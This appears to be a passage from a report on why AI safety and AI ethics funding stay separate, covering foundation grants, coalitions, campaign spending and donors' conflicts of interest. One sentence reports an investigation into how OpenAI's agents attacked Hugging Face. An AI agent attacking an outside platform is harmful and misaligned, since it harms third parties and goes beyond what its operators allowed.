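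The Hewlett Foundation (2026) included the AI Now Institute in a $10 million round of grants on the security of new technologies, along with the RAND Corporation, the Institute for Security and Technology and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. MacArthur's $2 million for AI Now was for its work on national security. Both grants concerned security, though AI Now had published one of the sharpest attacks on AI's turn to security. A foundation can therefore fund groups that disagree without requiring them to resolve their disagreement.

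The 2025 and 2026 grant announcements from Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute, Hewlett, Humanity AI and the OpenAI Foundation include no fund set up for both fields and no grant that requires an ethics group and a safety group to work together. This is at most weak evidence that no such funding exists, because the announcements are a small sample and several name only a funder's largest or most representative grants. A university, a government or a smaller foundation could also run such a scheme.

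Some initiatives come close to funding both fields. In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a plan to spend $100 million through 2031 and to convene people "who don't always see eye to eye — or even talk to each other". But its priorities are infrastructure, new technical vulnerabilities and global governance, so a group that works on biased lending would have trouble fitting them. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations and wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute co-founded it with Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty, and others. Its five lines of work include coordinating policy and campaign messages, but not making grants.

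The best example of safety funding that supports both fields may be the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to serve both. The Future of Life Institute, a safety funder, gave it general support in 2025, according to the institute's *2025 Grants*.

### Unions, faith groups and civil rights

The Future of Life Institute also funded groups outside AI safety. Its *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* describes a programme of up to $5 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $500,000, and says the debate about advanced AI had been "something of a closed shop". The programme's 14 projects include work with trade unions in Germany and Greece, a Buddhist initiative, a summit on AI and the arts, and a campaign for parents. The institute separately funded a faith initiative in Utah and a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project at an institute that studies marriage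 and child well-being.

Some of this money reached organisations that worked with safety groups on legislation. According to Granted AI, a directory of grants, the Economic Security Project received money for a campaign in Sacramento against the dominance of big technology companies. Its sister organisation, Economic Security Project Action, later signed the Senate letter on existential risk. The Young People's Alliance, which helped lead the letter of 30 June 2025, received a grant through its education fund for a youth-led AI framework and a civil society coalition.

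The institute decided to look for allies before the backlash, so the letters did not lead to the grants. First proposals were due by 4 February 2025, a week before Vance spoke in Paris and months before the House passed the moratorium, and the institute planned to decide in June. The moratorium then gave those allies something to oppose together. The grants don't prove that the institute bought anyone's support, since a youth group and a campaign against monopolies had their own reasons to defend state laws.

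None of the 14 project summaries mentions civil rights, discrimination or bias. A civil rights group could have applied, because the institute invited proposals about demographic and socioeconomic groups. But the institute was unlikely to fund projects "dismissive of the enormous implications and risks" of powerful AI, so anyone who shared Maréchal's view that existential risk is made up would have had little chance. That condition is understandable for a funder that exists to prevent catastrophe, but it means partners have to accept the safety side's main premise, while the institute did not ask applicants to do anything about discrimination.

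Coefficient Giving's announcement names no labour, faith or civil rights organisation, though it describes only a few of its grants.

### Campaign money

Some of the money went into the 2026 elections. The blog bradleclerc reports that Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, which it describes as a pair of super PACs, one Democratic and one Republican. (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but can't give them money directly.) On the other side, Leading the Future, which wants fewer rules and is backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, aimed to raise $125 million. Both figures come from the blog and the second is a target, so they give only a rough idea of the scale.

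Spending totals do not show whether the candidates ran on safety, equity or both. A group that supports both Republicans and Democrats has an obvious reason to stress catastrophe or children and to avoid race, as the Pro-Human declaration may have done. The rival endorsements by Sanders's supporters and AI risk groups also suggest that agreeing to regulate AI did not lead the two camps to back the same candidates.

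### How separate budgets keep groups apart

bradleclerc's main argument is about what happens to a researcher who wants to work in both fields. Suppose she plans to use interpretability, a tool from AI safety, to find where a language model stores racial stereotypes. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals listed 21 research directions, and a project about racial bias would not obviously match any of them. If she goes to Humanity AI instead, the reviewers may know a lot about community organising and nothing about the inside of a neural network. Neither funder has to object to her idea for both to turn it down.

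A researcher whose project spans both fields can emphasise whichever half the funder likes. If enough people do this, the work drifts towards one field or the other. Students notice which projects get funded and choose accordingly, and after several years few people are qualified to review a joint proposal.

bradleclerc also thinks that the quarrel itself pays. An ethics researcher who argues that extinction distracts from present harms gives a progressive foundation a reason to fund her, and a safety researcher who calls ethics work vague may please a donor who values technical rigour. Both can be sincere. Funders simply have less reason to reward the person who settles the argument than the people who keep it going.

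The same thing could happen to advocacy groups that agree, such as the civil rights and safety groups that each asked lawmakers for mandatory testing in 2026. If one group's grant is for work on housing and the other's is for work on biological weapons, each group will write its own bill and report to its own funder, because neither grant covers the months it would take to draft a joint bill.

It is harder to show how much funding contributes to the divide. Foundations choose people who already share their interests, so the split in funding may partly result from the split between the researchers. Roytburg and Miller counted 609 papers with vocabulary from both fields, so bradleclerc goes too far in saying that a researcher who tries to do both "basically doesn't exist". A better test would be to offer money for joint work and see who applied.

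### The case for separate money

The main argument for keeping the two fields' funding separate is that critics of AI companies need funders who don't depend on those companies. Safety money often comes from people with a stake in the industry. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Forbes India's *Change agents* estimates the couple's stake at $500 million. They moved it into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly, Tuna said, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They can no longer profit from it personally, but their charity would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

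AI safety's dependence on AI wealth may grow. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. A fall in their share prices could leave safety groups short of money just when the companies were cutting corners on safety.

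Depending on a funder doesn't necessarily mean obeying it, though. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The couple behind Coefficient Giving owned no stake in OpenAI, so an investigation of Anthropic would be a harder test of Redwood's independence. Ethics funders' money also comes from technology, including the Omidyar, Packard and Kapor fortunes, but those fortunes aren't tied to one or two AI developers in the same way.

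The OpenAI Foundation raises the same problem for community groups. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 non-profits that October, with no restrictions on how they spend it and no obligation to use OpenAI's products. A local newspaper that accepts the money is free to investigate OpenAI, but it may feel less free to do so when the grant comes up for renewal.

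All this is a good reason to keep company money away from the companies' critics, but it doesn't show that ethics and safety need separate funders. Ford and Packard could pay for a joint audit without Anthropic's money. The difference in budgets is a harder objection to shared funding. If a safety funder with $1 billion a year and a coalition with $100 million a year contributed to a common fund in proportion to their budgets, the safety funder would supply ten of every eleven dollars and could expect to choose the questions. Some ethics researchers already suspect that offers of technical tools mean, in bradleclerc's words, "your work only counts if it looks like our work". bradleclerc proposes giving them tools and money of their own, with no duty to collaborate. That would protect their independence, but it would not by itself bring the two fields closer.
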